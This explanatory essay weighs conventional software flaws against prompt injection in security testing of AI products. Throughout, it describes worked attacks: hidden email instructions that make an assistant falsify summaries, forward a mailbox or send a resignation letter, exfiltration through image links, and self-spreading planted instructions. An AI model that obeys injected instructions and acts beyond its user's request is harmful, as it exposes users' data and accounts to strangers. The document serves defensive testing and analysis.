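# Dividing security testing of AI products between conventional software flaws and attacks on the model

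## The two kinds of attack and the choice a testing team faces

Security testing of an AI product is an authorised search for ways to misuse software that contains a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. There are two kinds of attack on such a product. Some attacks exploit a conventional flaw, a software weakness that an attacker can use without influencing a model, such as a missing access check or a secret key left in public code. A model-level attack works by influencing what the model outputs or does. The best-known example is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Testers sell their time by the day, and time spent looking for one kind of attack is mostly unavailable for the other. Security practitioners disagree about how to divide the time between them.

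### An email assistant, layer by layer

One product that illustrates the disagreement is an assistant that reads a user's incoming email, summarises it, and can send messages and files on the user's behalf. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guidance page from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses a simpler version as its worked scenario. According to *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's website, some people have already set up assistants that read all their mail, draft some replies for approval and send others without it.

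The product has five layers:

- The web application and its accounts: the login page, the settings, the database that records which mailbox belongs to whom.
- The interfaces and cloud hosting behind it: the addresses at which other programs call the service, the storage that holds attachments, the keys that connect one part to another.
- Prompt assembly: the code that builds the text the model receives. It joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) to the user's request and to any documents it has retrieved, in this case emails.
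- The model, which in this example runs on an outside provider's servers.
- The tools, such as "search mailbox" and "send message", and the permissions that come with them.

The tools make the assistant an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling other software. To send an email, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, and ordinary code reads the request and sends the email with whatever permissions the developer gave that code.

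In *The AI Security Playbook*, written for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, Bozdemir says the provider secures the model and its hosting, while the company that builds on it is responsible for prompts, retrieved data, tools, permissions and user access. Bozdemir compares this arrangement to cloud computing.

### Three attacks on the assistant

In the first attack, someone steals another user's attachment without involving the model. The attacker opens an ordinary account and looks at how the browser fetches a file. The request contains a file number, which the attacker changes. The server checks that the attacker has logged in but not who owns the file, so it returns a stranger's contract.

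An attacker can produce the false summary without an account. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to describe the message as a routine invoice that the finance department has already approved. The prompt-assembly code pastes the whole email into the prompt, including the white text, and the model repeats the claim in its summary. The attack changes only the text on the user's screen, without running a tool or moving a file, so the harm depends on whether the user believes it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is inside content that the model reads while working.

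A milder case appears in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. In a tool that explains software weaknesses, a user types an extra instruction into a field meant for a catalogue number, and the tool finishes its answer in pirate verse. Attacks that affect only the answer can matter more than this. The security firm NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* opens with a chatbot whose makers had one rule, that it must never reveal its system prompt. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a rephrased request that was not in the makers' test suite.

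The forwarded inbox is OWASP's scenario, and it goes like this:

1. The attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward it to an outside address.
2. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the prompt-assembly code puts the attacker's email in front of the model.
3. The model follows the instruction. It outputs a request to search, then a request to send.
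4. The tool code carries out both requests, because the developer chose a plug-in that can send as well as read and gave it a login that covers both.

OWASP offers three separate fixes, none of which changes the model: a plug-in that can only read, a login with read-only scope, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. OWASP's assistant only has to summarise mail, so the first two remove nothing it needs. An assistant whose selling point is that it answers mail must be able to send, so its maker has to use the approval step or narrower permissions, such as a rule that the tool may send files only to people already in the conversation.

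This is a chained attack, which belongs to both kinds because it needs both a manipulated model and a weakness in the software or permissions around it. The attacker can't use the broad permission if the model ignores the hidden instruction, and can't get anything out of the mailbox if that permission is removed. A tester who looked at only the software or only the model would miss how the two combine. The first might rate the overly broad login as minor, having found no way to exploit it, and the second might rate the model's obedience to strangers' emails as minor, having seen it produce only odd text.

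Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, call a vulnerability "LLM-in-the-loop" when exploiting it requires the model to act. The model may write code or a database query that other software then runs, choose a tool or fill in its arguments, or produce output that other software displays or parses unsafely. The forwarded inbox fits the tool case, while the stolen attachment falls outside the definition. The false summary is hard to classify because it requires the model to act but ends with a person reading it, whereas each of the three routes above ends with software doing something unsafe.

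### How testers scope an assessment

Security is usually assessed with a penetration test, in which testers make a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a system and report their findings as a list. CREST (2023), a body that accredits testing firms, divides the test into scoping, delivery and sign-off, and lets the buyer and tester agree what to test. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) is more prescriptive for firms in its scheme. It requires the two sides to name the system, the threats, the component technologies and the types of test, and to agree on a realistic amount of time. The testers must then prioritise the areas they consider riskiest. This last requirement is hard to meet for an AI product because it assumes that someone knows where the greatest risks are.

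Security testing is measured in tester-days, each of which is one day of one tester's work. The British firm Pen Test Partners, or PTP (2024), sets its price from the number of days and a day rate. Claranet (2024) has the customer list targets, such as network addresses and applications, on a form and works out the number of days from that. PentesterLab's *Scoping a pentest* estimates that one job would take one person only two to three days, including the report. An older guide, *Pre-engagement Interactions* from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), advises adding 20% to any estimate to allow for interruptions.

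Scoping also sets when testing starts and stops, which systems are off limits, and who has to consent. According to PTES, a customer's permission does not extend to its suppliers, so testers also need the hosting company's agreement. The question of consent also comes up when the model runs on someone else's servers. The first of the Cloud Security Alliance's scoping questions for AI systems is whether the product calls an established provider's model, since such providers take responsibility for securing it. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in August 2026 CREST added a standard for firms that test AI systems, because buyers had no recognised way to judge whether a firm could do it.

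The testers finish by writing a report. Under the NCSC rules, they rate each finding high, medium, low or informational, weighing the technical severity of the weakness against its impact on this customer and the controls already in place. A high-risk finding is in the testers' top band for likelihood and impact. The owner then fixes what it can or chooses to, and the share of findings it resolves is the fix rate. Testers often come back for a retest, which PTES recommends limiting to a set period after the report. A flaw in software that other people run may also lead to an advisory, a public record of the flaw's type, severity and affected versions.

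Suppose the maker of the email assistant buys ten tester-days and sets two aside for the report and the retest. Trying every interface with every kind of account could fill the remaining eight, and so could writing hostile emails.

### Testing something that varies

Anyone who sends the altered request gets the attachment every time, so it is easy to meet CREST's requirement that a report contain enough for the client to replicate each issue. The false summary is harder to replicate. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the client may paste in the same email and get a good summary. MITRE therefore advises running the same test case several times, and testing again whenever the product gets a new model or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) change.

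The natural measure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal. If a hidden instruction works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once will miss it nine times out of ten. The tester needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95), assuming that the tries are independent. Even 30 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. An attacker can keep sending email, and an instruction that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 messages.

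Those repeats test only one wording of an attack. As NVISO points out, nobody can list every hostile input or every acceptable output, so a tester can only set bounds on the model's behaviour and check those. A script can run the repeats, so testers are more likely to spend their time inventing different attacks and deciding which outputs count as failures.

The two kinds of flaw also differ in how easily they can be fixed. A programmer can fix the flaw that let the attacker steal the attachment by adding an ownership check, and the retest takes minutes. Prompt injection has no equivalent patch. According to NVISO, this is because the developer's instructions and the attacker's email reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably separates the trusted part from the rest.

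How thoroughly a flaw can be repaired depends on the product. For the tool that produced pirate verse, MITRE's fix is to reject any input that is not a well-formed catalogue number. An email assistant can't restrict its input this way, because an email may contain any text. In another MITRE example, a joke-telling bot reveals a secret token from its system prompt when asked. A stricter instruction helps, but MITRE also suggests changing the design so that the prompt contains no secrets.

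OWASP gave similar advice in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, developers should assume that the model will eventually be fooled, and should limit what it is allowed to do and what its output can reach. Much of the software around the model is ordinary code. NVISO notes that login checks, rate limits and output filters still respond the same way to the same input, and testers can keep using conventional methods on them. A fair amount of the testing for the forwarded inbox is therefore conventional.

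### Two ways to label a finding

Testers and databases label findings with one or both of two schemes. One is CWE, which gives each type of weakness a number. MITRE's *CWE-1448*, published in April 2026, lists the 17 weaknesses that matter most for AI products. Four are specific to AI and 13 are general software weaknesses, although MITRE also files three of the four as general.

The other scheme is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks. The edition released in August (OWASP, 2026) also maps its risks to CWE. It ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). A vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

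The attacks on the email assistant might come out like this:

| Attack | CWE label | OWASP 2026 label |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen attachment | CWE-862, missing authorization | Sensitive information disclosure, at a stretch |
| False summary | CWE-1427, prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Forwarded inbox | CWE-1427 and CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges | Prompt injection and excessive agency |

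Even these are debatable. MITRE cautions that indirect prompt injection may need a label other than CWE-1427 if the root cause is that the developer trusted an untrustworthy source. MITRE's catalogue also gives "excessive agency", third on OWASP's list of language-model risks, as another name for CWE-250, a general software weakness. Bozdemir likewise pairs excessive agency with privilege escalation, and pairs prompt injection with the older attack of inserting commands into a database query.

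Real vulnerability records also carry two labels. A November 2026 record in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, concerns Kiro Web, an Amazon coding service. Crafted content that the agent repeated back to the user could let a stranger run commands in a subscriber's development environment, but only when the agent ran on certain models. The record has both CWE-78, operating-system command injection, and CWE-1427.

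Counts of "conventional" and "AI" findings are therefore unreliable, because the same bug can be counted as either. The forwarded inbox, for example, is a conventional finding if the tester files it under CWE-250 and an AI finding if they file it under prompt injection. MITRE acknowledges that it is still hard to tell AI-related attacks from the underlying weaknesses.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk on OWASP's list, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. The list reflects a wider disagreement about testing priorities. One view is that testers should deal with ordinary software flaws first. Another is that model manipulation will dominate as agents gain autonomy and tools, so testing should shift towards it. A third is that such attacks are already common but hardly anyone notices them.

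## The arguments for each priority

The case for testing conventional flaws first starts with how much effort an attack takes. To get a stranger's attachment out of the email assistant, an attacker can change the file number or write hostile emails until the model follows the instructions in one. Most attackers only care about getting the file and will try changing the number first because it is easier, so a tester with eight days should probably do the same.

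The security blogger chasepd applies similar reasoning to a car dealer's chatbot that agrees to sell a car for $1. In this reconstruction, the chatbot can call a purchasing function that takes a car number, a quantity and a price. The model fills in the customer's price instead of looking up the real one, and the server accepts it. The customer could have sent the same request directly to the server, so the flaw is that the server accepts a price from the buyer when it should look the price up itself. The blogger draws the same conclusion about a restaurant bot that passes on an order for 18 million glasses of water, and about a bot that gives one user's data to another because it has access to everyone's.

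Injection can also take less effort than exploiting a software flaw. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security firm Zenity sent a series of emails to a customer-service agent modelled on a real company's. The agent emailed back records from the customer database, and Sharbat didn't have to break any software. If a company's website is well built but the agent behind it is easy to manipulate, attackers will target the agent.

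Conventional flaws such as the missing ownership check also have known fixes, so a tester-day that finds one leads to a lasting improvement. AI products seem to have plenty of such flaws. SC Media reports that researchers at Kudelski Security found two flaws in an AI tool called PR-Agent and could use them to raise their own privileges and change the tool's keys and settings. The case for spending tester-days is weaker for the many well-understood flaws that automated scanners can find. Scanners are less able to find missing ownership checks, because they have no information about who should own which file.

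### Thacker's argument that injection is only the delivery

Joseph Thacker, who earns bug bounties (payments from companies to outsiders who report flaws), makes the most developed argument for looking beyond the injection itself. His *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025) describes three bugs in an imaginary application that lets people chat with their email. In each, the attacker emails the victim a note addressed to the AI, and the victim later asks for a summary of their mail.

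- The application displays images in the model's answers. The note tells the model to include an image whose web address contains the summary. The victim's browser tries to load the image and so sends the summary to the attacker's server. The application should ask the user before it loads anything from outside, or accept images only from a short list of trusted domains.
- The application can send email. The attack is much like the forwarded inbox, and the fix is again to make the user approve every outgoing message.
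- The application can fetch web pages, and the note gives the model an address to visit with the summary attached. Removing web access is the safest fix, and asking for approval is the next best. A third option is to let the model fetch only addresses that the user has supplied.

The attacker's email is nearly the same for each bug, but the fixes differ, and none of them changes the model. Thacker concludes that around 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do with its output. He also recommends adding a rule to the system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in emails, but says that attackers can usually get around it.

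The 95% figure is an estimate, and Thacker gives no count to support it. Bounty hunting may also have skewed it. Companies pay for bugs with a demonstrated impact, so an injection that only produces a bad answer is less likely to earn anything. A bounty hunter's findings would therefore include few such injections even if they were common.

Thacker makes an exception for products that exist to provide the model's judgement. His example is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can get text into the logs can tell the model to ignore a real break-in. No permission setting prevents this, because the harm comes from the model doing nothing. A person could review everything the model dismisses, but then the company wouldn't need the model. Thacker extends the exception to any application where a model makes critical decisions from untrusted input alone, without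 oversight. The developer can only improve the system prompt, filter the input, use a better-trained model, and accept the remaining risk.

Spot checks don't help much. If a person rechecks a random 5% of the alerts the model dismisses, an attacker who needs to hide one alert still succeeds 95% of the time.

This exception may cover well over 5% of cases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. The false summary in the email assistant is another example if the user pays the invoice because of it. Models that screen insurance claims or moderate posts would have the same problem.

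### Whether injection is a vulnerability in itself

Thacker's friend Daniel Miessler publicly disagreed. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) first tries to state the opposing view fairly, comparing injection to a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden. On that view, the hose is only the means of delivery, and the vulnerability is that the plants can't survive the poison.

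Miessler responds with an analogy to the Pope, who has to walk through crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers makes him vulnerable, even if he accepts the risk as part of his job. Listing the risk is useful because someone may then ask whether he could use a body double. Similarly, developers who record prompt injection as a vulnerability may keep looking for designs that avoid it, such as signing instructions. Miessler also argues that prompt injection should be classed the same way as SQL injection. Everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability because the database can't tell commands from user input, and a model has the same problem with prompts.

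Miessler and Thacker disagree mostly about whether to call prompt injection a "vulnerability". Miessler doesn't claim that injection can be patched, and Thacker grants that it is sometimes the whole problem. MITRE has in effect sided with Miessler by giving prompt injection its own CWE number.

How a flaw is labelled affects whether it gets fixed. Thacker complains that companies reject reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, even though fixing a leak through images would leave a leak through email open. He wants testers to name the effect in the title, as in "Unauthorized Web Requests via AI Agent". Miessler accepts that a bounty report should demonstrate an attack and its impact, and says that reports without them are causing problems for the people who sort them. Thacker's naming suits a penetration-test report, where the developer needs to know what to change.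 Miessler's approach is more useful earlier, when a company can still decide not to put a model where it can be attacked this way.

### Why a prompt has no parameterised query

The case for putting model-level attacks first rests on a comparison with older technology. Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) begins with the telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but people could always find new ones. The company solved the problem only by redesigning the system in the 1980s to send commands on a separate channel.

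SQL injection comes from the same mistake. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by pasting in the user's text, for example between the quotation marks in "find the customer whose name is '...'". If a user types `' OR 1=1 --`, the first character closes the quotation early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command and returns every customer.

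The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the user's text separately as the value for the blank. The database then searches for a customer whose name is exactly that text and finds none. This works for any text the user could type.

A prompt has no blank reserved for data. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can put markers around an email to show that it is data, or train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the email. He therefore thinks developers may never be able to stop prompt injection the way they stopped SQL injection.

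Schneier adds that separating the two would defeat much of the purpose, because people want the data to affect what the model does. If a colleague writes "please send the contract to Ana instead", a good email assistant has to take that into account. He also gives an example that falls within Thacker's exception, a traffic camera whose AI ignores a particular number plate because someone held up a carefully worded sign.

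*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with three older attacks, which insert SQL, scripts or operating-system commands. All four have the same root cause, but only prompt injection has an unpredictable outcome or can arrive as an image or a sound. SQL injection mostly damages the database, whereas a prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to use.

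Miessler and David C use the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection for opposite purposes, but they don't contradict each other. Miessler argues that the two are the same flaw and should have the same name. David C worries that developers who think they are alike will expect the same fix, and Miessler agrees that the lack of such a fix makes prompt injection the worse of the two.

This premise is about today's models. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* says only that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be immune, or how much of the weakness comes from training.

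David C also fears that companies are repeating with AI what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal. His advice is mostly about the software around the model, although his forecast sounds like a reason to shift testing towards the model itself. He recommends limits on the agent's actions, enforced by ordinary code, and logs that show failed tool calls. People on both sides rely on the premise that nobody can patch prompt injection. Some conclude that it is the most dangerous problem and should come first, and others that testers should spend their time on something developers can fix.

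### Whether finding more injections helps

Sander Schulhoff takes the second position. He ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he says that most of the industry sells two products: automated red-teaming tools, which generate attack prompts, and guardrails, which are usually models that classify text as harmful or not. The tools always find something, he says, because every current model is breakable. The vendor shows the results to an alarmed security chief, then sells the company a guardrail, which attackers can also break.

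Schulhoff argues that a model's weaknesses can't be patched the way a software bug can, and that guardrails don't solve the problem. He puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeroes, so a guardrail that caught 99% of them would still miss a one followed by 999,998 zeroes. This doesn't show much on its own, because a web server can also receive an astronomical number of different requests, and a single check that the user owns the requested data deals with all of them. His better evidence is a study he carried out with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They adapted their attacks to each defence, and broke guardrails and other defences whose makers had reported good results.

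Schulhoff would still test AI products, but only where the model connects to other software, for flaws such as badly set data permissions or code that runs outside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). He says model-level attacks are no concern in 99% of deployments, such as chatbots without tools. Like Thacker's 95%, this figure isn't based on a count. Schulhoff sells courses and red-teaming engagements, so he benefits if companies think they need expertise more than automated tools.

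Mindgard's *AI Security is Greater than Model Testing, It's an AppSec Problem* (2025) makes a similar case with an analogy. If a developer connected a database to the internet without any access controls, a tester could fill a report with SQL injections without helping the developer decide what to fix first. Mindgard, which also sells AI red-teaming, thinks attacking a bare model is much the same.

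OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company built to test the agent in its web browser. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times. OpenAI retrains the agent on the attacks that succeed and uses them to improve the monitoring and safeguards around it. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, but expects each round to make attacks harder to carry out.

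OpenAI can do this because it trains the model. The maker of the email assistant rents one and usually can't retrain it.

The number of attacks a test finds is a poor guide to how well retraining on them will protect the model. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities, who ran two attack tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. In their worst results, the copy trained on the larger collection was compromised on 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy on 11.

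Forty tasks is a small test, and the researchers had picked ones that simple attacks could already break. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. The researchers think the attack tools kept reusing a few tricks in new words. When they rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check each action against the user's request, standard attacks got through less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Finding attacks can therefore help someone who can retrain the model, provided the attacks differ from one another.

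A long list of working injections is much less useful to a tester working for the email assistant's maker, because one or two are enough to show that the model will sometimes obey a stranger. According to SC Media, Rich Harang of Nvidia tells designers to assume prompt injection, as OWASP does. A tester who takes this literally can skip the hostile emails, send the tool code the requests that a hijacked model would make, and see which ones it carries out. This is conventional testing, and it gives the same result every time.

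### How each tool adds to the damage

The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. David C says developers of agents that call tools should plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to those tools. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attack needs both a source, which is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

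Suppose the email assistant reads emails, attachments and calendar invitations, and can send mail, display images and fetch web addresses. These three sources and three sinks make nine possible routes. If its maker adds a browser tool that reads web pages and fills in forms, the tool is both a source and a sink, so there are now four of each and 16 possible routes. Some of these won't work in practice, but the number of routes grows much faster than the number of tools.

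The same arithmetic supports Thacker's argument, because a control on a sink covers every source that leads to it. The developer therefore has to secure four sinks, regardless of how many routes lead to them.

A shorter essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the first of seven stages in an attack that resembles ordinary malware. The attacker may then bypass the model's safety training, have it list the tools and data it can reach, plant instructions that persist, control it remotely, spread to other systems, and finally steal or break something. An instruction buried in a mail archive can take effect again each time the assistant summarises old mail. If it also tells the assistant to copy it into outgoing messages, it can infect the recipients' assistants. Schneier and colleagues also assume that injection will succeed, and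 want defenders to block the later stages.

Much of that blocking is ordinary permission work, so the two sides nearly agree here. But the tester needs to know where to look, and someone who has only tested websites may never think to check whether an email from a stranger can change the assistant's memory.

### When the harmful action is the agent's job

Fixing what lies downstream of the model is easiest when the attacker wants something that the product doesn't need to do. OpenAI's automated attacker found an attack that relied on sending email, which the browser agent did need to do. It put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user then asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter.

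The permissions in this demonstration were fine. An agent that handles email has to read and send it, and the chief executive is a normal recipient. A rule that the agent may only write to existing contacts would not have blocked the letter.

The argument about the $1 car also fails for indirect injection. It depends on the attacker being the customer, who could have sent the same request without the chatbot. Here the attacker is a stranger who has no access to the account and uses the agent to act with the user's permissions. Limiting the agent to those permissions doesn't help, because they are what the attacker is after. chasepd accepts that injection is a real danger in coding agents and AI browsers, where a model that can do a lot works out of the user's sight.

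There are still some downstream controls, and each has a price:

- **Approval.** The user confirms each message, as Thacker suggests. This would have stopped the resignation if the user had read the request before clicking "accept". It also means more work for someone who bought an agent to save work.
- **Limits.** OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company's software limits the amount. This reduces the loss without preventing it: with a limit of $50 per customer, 1,000 dishonest customers can still take $50,000.
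- **Reduced privileges.** David C likes a rule that came out of an online discussion, under which a model that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could then no longer send mail as the user. That is safe, but it removes the feature that the product exists to provide. David C accepts that some products may not be a good use of a language model.

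Another approach is to settle the agent's permissions before it reads anything untrusted. Schulhoff says that under a defence called CaMeL, an assistant asked only for a summary gets permission to read mail but not to send it. He argued that this fails when a request needs both, as in "forward today's operational emails to my chief of staff". In February 2026 he added a correction, saying that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that the attack he described doesn't work against it. Design may therefore prevent more attacks than he first thought. However, Brodt and colleagues describe a way around a related defence, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads untrusted text. The attacker plants text instructing the model to wait until the user says "thanks" and act then, when the plan no longer applies.

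For an agent like this, the model's own resistance to manipulation is part of the defence. Sending test requests to the tool code can't measure that resistance, so testers have to write hostile emails and give them to the agent.

### Which premises evidence could test

No evidence will settle whether prompt injection should be called a "vulnerability". Most of the other premises are factual claims that testers could check.

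| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Attackers take the cheapest route, which is usually a conventional flaw | Investigations of break-ins at products that offered both routes; tester-days needed per working attack of each kind |
| Owners fix conventional flaws once they know about them | Fix rates by type of finding, confirmed by retests |
| Most harm from injection depends on a fixable weakness downstream | Repairs that owners made after confirmed attacks, and whether users lost a feature they needed |
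| Developers can't reliably separate instructions from data in a prompt | Attackers who adapt to each new defence |
| Each tool increases the harm from one injection | Experiments that add tools one at a time, with the same model and the same attacks |
| Agents can misuse correct permissions | Attack success rates against agents that have only the permissions their task needs |

Some of these premises are easier to refute than to confirm. Repeated failures of defences would not prove that prompt injection can never have an equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, but a single defence that kept holding against determined attackers would be strong evidence that it can. The premise about tools is close to true by definition if it refers to the worst case, so the experiments would need to measure how often attackers reach that case.

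Break-in records are the most direct evidence of what attackers do, but the low number of recorded injections can be explained in two ways. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP says that security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. The number would also be low if attackers seldom used injection because something easier was available.

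## Flaws found in AI products: public advisories and paid tests

The two large records of flaws in AI products are the public advisories for open-source software and the findings of firms that companies pay to test their products. Both include flaws that no attacker has ever used. Advisories for AI software mostly describe conventional flaws, while prompt injection is the largest category in the most detailed set of paid tests. Much of this difference comes from which flaws enter each record and how people label them.

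### Advisories for AI software

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 advisories that appeared on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026, using search terms such as "gpt", "llama" and "langchain". The advisories cover 133 packages of reusable code. After reading each package's documentation, the researchers judged that 33 packages, with 35 advisories in total, were general software with only a weak connection to a language model.

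Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness specific to language models. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, is the most common label, with 24 uses. Command injection and unsafe deserialization have 22 each. In unsafe deserialization, a program loads a malicious file and runs the attacker's code while unpacking it.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because it rests on the CWE labels already in the advisories. One example is a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that builds prompts from templates. An attacker who controls a template can run code on the server. The label, code injection, is correct, but it would be the same if the package had nothing to do with AI. GitHub's records have no field for whether a model plays any part in the attack, so counting model-level attacks requires reading each advisory.

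Shifat and colleagues drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 whose packages had a real or possible connection to language models. Two of the researchers assigned each advisory every OWASP 2025 risk category that fit. Supply chain was the most common category, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. The counts overlap because 37 advisories have more than one category.

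The supply chain figure is less informative than it looks. OWASP uses that category for risks from other people's models, data and components. Nearly any flaw in a package is a supply chain risk for whoever installs it, so a database of packages is bound to contain many of them. Many of the 44 are also ordinary software flaws, including nine cases of operating-system command injection and six of missing authentication.

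Of the 18 prompt injections, 13 are chained attacks, which also have at least one of two other labels. Ten are labelled "improper output handling", which means that software trusted the model's output without checking it. Ten are labelled "excessive agency", and seven have both labels. In one chained attack, the attacker's text changes the arguments that the model gives to a tool, and the tool passes them to the server, which runs them as a command. Such attacks fit Thacker's argument that injection is usually just the means of delivery.

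### Flaws that need the model to act

Ma and colleagues wanted to isolate the flaws that an attacker can use only through the model. They started with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888 public vulnerability records for them. Five security researchers read the records and traced each attack from the attacker's input to the point where it does damage. They set aside 2,772 records as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were flaws in language-model software that an attacker could use without the model, and 41 needed the model to act.

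These flaws make up 1.4% of all the records (41 of 2,888) or 35% of those the researchers judged relevant (41 of 116), so people on either side of the argument could quote the number they prefer. The smaller percentage understates how common such flaws are in products like the email assistant, because a great many of the records have nothing to do with language models. The larger one depends on the researchers' judgement of relevance. They also left doubtful cases out of the 41. They report that only 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier collection by other researchers needed the model.

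In 20 of the 41 cases, software runs code the model wrote. Seven involve a database query the model wrote, and in another seven the model chooses a tool or fills in its arguments. The remaining seven involve software that displays or parses the model's output unsafely.

Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% are rated critical, the top severity band. Ma and colleagues say this is well above the share for other flaws. The gap over other flaws in language-model software is 15.5 percentage points in their abstract but 28.8 in the body of the paper. A high share isn't surprising in either case, because a program that runs whatever code a model writes may give an attacker control of the whole server. An injection that only produces a misleading answer doesn't meet the definition, so it can't lower the share. The 51.2% therefore describes chained attacks in published software and would be a bad estimate for prompt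 injection in general.

Developers had already fixed all 116 flaws, so Ma and colleagues could test whether AI tools could also repair them. One of the 41 was in LlamaIndex, a library that let a model write database queries and then ran them. An attacker could get the model to write a query containing the command ATTACH DATABASE, which creates a file on the server. An automated repair tool blocked the word "attach", which broke harmless queries containing it. The human developers instead used a database feature that refuses the action itself. An attacker can still manipulate the model, but the resulting query no longer creates a file.

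Thacker would predict this, and the other 40 also have fixes in ordinary code. But this isn't a fair test of Thacker's claim, because a weakness that nobody knew how to patch would have been much less likely to end up in a collection of patched software.

Flaws that needed the model do seem to take more work to fix. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of repair tool and AI model. On average, these repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed the model and 36.6% of the others, and all 20 did worse on the first group. The developers' own patches were also longer for that group, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14. Some of the gap in automated repair may come from other differences between the groups. The odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for the flaws that needed the model, but only 22% lower after adjusting for all the other factors the researchers considered, such as programming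 language and severity. The AI models in the trial included GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and newer ones would probably repair more of both kinds of flaw.

### What testing firms report

Paid tests cover finished products, including those that run on a company's own servers and never appear in an advisory database. The largest published set comes from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and has the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyse the results. The institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the findings from AI tests as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests.

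The figures are shares of findings, not counts per product, so they don't show that an AI product has nearly three times as many serious flaws as an ordinary one. Suppose a test of a web application produces 25 findings, of which 3 (12%) are high risk and the others are small matters such as an outdated setting. If a test of an AI product produces 6 findings and 2 are high risk, the share is 33%, even though the AI product has fewer serious flaws. Cyentia's public summary doesn't include the number of findings in a typical test of each type.

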